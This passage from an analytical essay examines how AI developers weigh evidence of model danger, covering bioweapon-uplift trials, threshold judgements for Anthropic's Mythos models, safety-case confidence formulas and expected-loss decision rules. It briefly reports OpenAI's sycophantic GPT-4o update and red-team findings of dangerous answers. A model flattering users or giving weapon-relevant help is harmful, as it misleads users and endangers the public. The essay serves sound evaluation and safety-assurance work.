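A benchmark measures only the middle term, using questions that experts wrote. Novices may not know what to ask, and they may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A high benchmark score and a trial result showing a small benefit can therefore both be accurate. Evaluators who wrote out the chain would have seen in advance that the benchmark left two terms unmeasured.

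A synthesis of this evidence would still have described the models of summer 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do, because models, tools and users' skills were all changing. An analyst could add a parameter for the difference between those models and today's, but the trial provides no basis for estimating its size. The trial also supplied the materials and equipment, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

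### Later trials and a threshold judgement

Later studies have mostly tested trained biologists. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, cites Anthropic's June system card as showing that general biologists working with Claude Mythos 5 matched the scores of specialists in the field. In that card, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

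For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave five biologists with doctorates 16 hours each to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Each worked with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the others. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

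This exercise had no group working without the model, so it doesn't measure uplift the way the novice trial did. It relies on participants' opinions of how they would have managed alone, and the novice trial's results are a reason to distrust such opinions. Over that trial's eight weeks, people who used language models came to think them less helpful, while people who had no access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

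In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes include evidence for and against that judgment. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging whether an idea was new.

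Even the estimates of time saved are hard to compare. *Five Things* reports 72.5 working days saved in the exercise with Mythos 5, an older model than Mythos 5.2. Mythos is unlikely to have become five times less useful in five months, so the tasks, graders or definitions probably differed.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict on CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what number would have changed it. Each model does somewhat better than the last, and each time the company decides that the improvement is not enough to change the verdict. A model may one day improve suddenly, and Mowshowitz doubts that these tests will reveal it in advance.

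A synthesis would have addressed the first complaint, because it needs the probability of each result both for a model that has crossed the threshold and for one that hasn't. For example, if a world-leading specialist's plan would also score 3 out of 10 for feasibility after 16 hours, a low score is no evidence that the model falls short of such a specialist. The best report for Mythos 5.2 came from a team of experts in the field, which suggests that the format may lower scores. Anthropic could test this by having a few world-leading specialists do the same exercise without a model.

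The second complaint is harder to answer. No model is known to have crossed CB-2, so the expected results for such a model would be guesses. A calculation based on earlier models would also fail to predict a sudden leap.

### Worst findings and expert judgement

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block releases based on qualitative signals even when measures such as A/B tests look good. This is a step toward a simple rule that when findings conflict, the decision should be based on the worst reproducible one. The best argument for the rule is that a dangerous answer reproduced by a red team is still dangerous even if the model refuses other requests. The rule is also easy for outsiders to check, and a developer can't get around it by adding easy tests.

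Acting on any single warning sign risks false alarms. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, points out that a release process like OpenAI's produces something like hundreds of signals, and that it feels risky to rely on a qualitative judgement when the other scores look fine. If 100 independent signals each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, 99.4% of sound models would trigger at least one. Requiring an independent repeat of each alarm reduces this to 22%. The repeat must use a different judge to be independent.

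The rule also gives developers a reason not to look hard for problems, because a company that hires a good team for a month would be blocked more often than one that hires a weak team for a day. To be workable, the rule has to specify in advance how hard the team will search and which findings are bad enough to count.

Expert judgement avoids such rigidity because experts can respond to things that nobody put in a test, as OpenAI's testers did when every measure looked fine. But experts can also be badly wrong. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the novices with only the internet and 27% of those with language models would complete the core laboratory tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

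Experts also express likelihood in words that people interpret differently. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, for example, planners received an assessment that it had a "fair chance". In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) cite this as a reason to use numbers. They contrast it with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers trusted a precise risk estimate over engineers' serious worries about seals in cold weather. A sensible compromise is to have testers record a probability and a reason before they see the other results. After enough releases, the company could calculate how much weight to give the testers' concerns.

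### Safety cases and their numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a claim, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The evidence can include tests, expert opinion and data from real use. The main advantage of making the reasoning explicit is that a critic can point to the exact step that fails. A safety case for the GPT-4o update would have had to explain why users' approval showed that the update was good for them.

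Safety engineers have doubts about how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that most AI safety cases begin after the developer has built the model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, not just because the aircraft don't crash when tested. A document written at the end to justify a release can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. They see a similar worry in the alignment researcher Greenblatt's objection that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

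A safety case doesn't automatically show how confident anyone should be in its conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate this for part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, and all of them had to hold. They used two formulas:

product: confidence in the conclusion = c₁ × c₂ × … × c₇

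sum of doubts: doubt about the conclusion = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇

Each c is the confidence in one component, and each d is the doubt about it, 1 − c. The product of the confidences assumes that the components are independent, but the sum of the doubts is an upper limit on the doubt about the conclusion even if they are not. With seven components, an assessor needs 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion under either formula. With 90% confidence in each, the product is 48%, and the doubts add up to 70%, so confidence in the conclusion could be as low as 30%.

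Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in claims about future events, and a full safety case would have many more than seven components. They made the inputs more reproducible by having language models play a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. But such panellists are likely to share errors, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both formulas, no longer recommend them for general use. The formulas give very low confidence in the top claim and largely ignore the shape of the argument. Their new method takes into account why a claim has several supporting claims. The supporting claims may cover different circumstances, or they may address the same circumstances in different ways, in which case a second supporting claim can raise confidence. Where the dependence between them is unknown, the method can use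 Fréchet bounds, which give the range of possible values for the joint probability of two events.

Suppose the argument from a benchmark has a 10% chance of being unsound and the argument from a red team has a 5% chance.

| How the conclusion depends on the two arguments | Doubt if they are independent | Range if the dependence is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | 14.5% | 10% to 15% |
| Either one is enough | 0.5% | 0% to 5% |

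Independence hardly matters when the conclusion needs both arguments, which is why Barrett and colleagues got 99.3% from both formulas. But when either argument is enough on its own, wrongly assuming independence could understate the doubt tenfold. Developers who say that several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion are usually treating each kind as enough on its own. Littlewood and Wright found that, in such cases, linked doubts reduce the value of adding a second argument.

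In Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, an assessor first checks that the argument's logic holds, then looks for objections, and only then estimates confidence, because they don't want numbers to replace the argument. They also use the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to check whether a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. They acknowledge that the probabilities remain subjective.

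### Computing a posterior

The fourth option is to put the evidence into one probability model and compute a posterior. Its great advantage is that people have to say how each result would differ if the AI model were unsafe. In the GPT-4o case, this would have changed which way the A/B test's evidence pointed. The method can also show which assumption the answer depends on. In the medicine example, that was the share of harmful answers that users report.

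Critics say that numbers in safety arguments give a false sense of precision, and the Challenger disaster shows that the danger is real. But a verdict of "unlikely" also relies on guesses about how strong and how independent the evidence is, and it is harder to criticize. A better objection is that a posterior covers only the possibilities in the model, so it makes sense to compute one for a narrow quantity and use it inside a safety case, where reviewers can challenge the assumptions and a single alarming finding can still stop a release.

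### Belief and decision

None of these methods for reaching a belief determines what a developer should do. That also depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the harm that extra safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the aim is to minimise the expected loss, the safeguards are worth having when:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as the cost of safeguards, the break-even probability is 0.1%. A company that is 98% sure its model is not dangerous should still add the safeguards, because a 2% chance is 20 times the break-even point.

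Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but still applied the expanded safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, which restrict access to biology information that could be used for research or weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the same conclusion and the same safeguards for that model. In November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released Fable 5.2, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, to everyone. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. A dispute about whether a model has crossed a threshold may therefore matter less than it seems, provided the safeguards work.

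The same formula applies to the GPT-4o update. If a bad update does ten times as much damage as a delay, the break-even probability is 10%. Someone who saw a 6% chance that the update was sycophantic would release it, while someone who saw a 33% chance would hold it back.

A low harm rate is not enough to justify a release. If a chatbot gives 1 dangerous answer per 100 million requests and receives 10 million requests a day, it will give one about every ten days. That rate would be very good if the worst result were an upset stomach, but not if each answer could help someone start an epidemic.

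Uncertainty also raises the expected harm, because the rate can exceed the central estimate by more than it can fall below it. In the medicine example, adding a shared error hardly moved the central estimate, but it raised the average over plausible rates from about 1.5 to about 1.9 harmful answers per 1,000. A developer who looks only at the central estimate would miss that increase.

The calculation needs a value for L, which no benchmark or red team can supply. It also matters who chooses that value, because the developer pays for the safeguards and loses the sales, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a weapon. A company that counts only its own losses will set the break-even probability too high, even if everything it believes about the model is correct.
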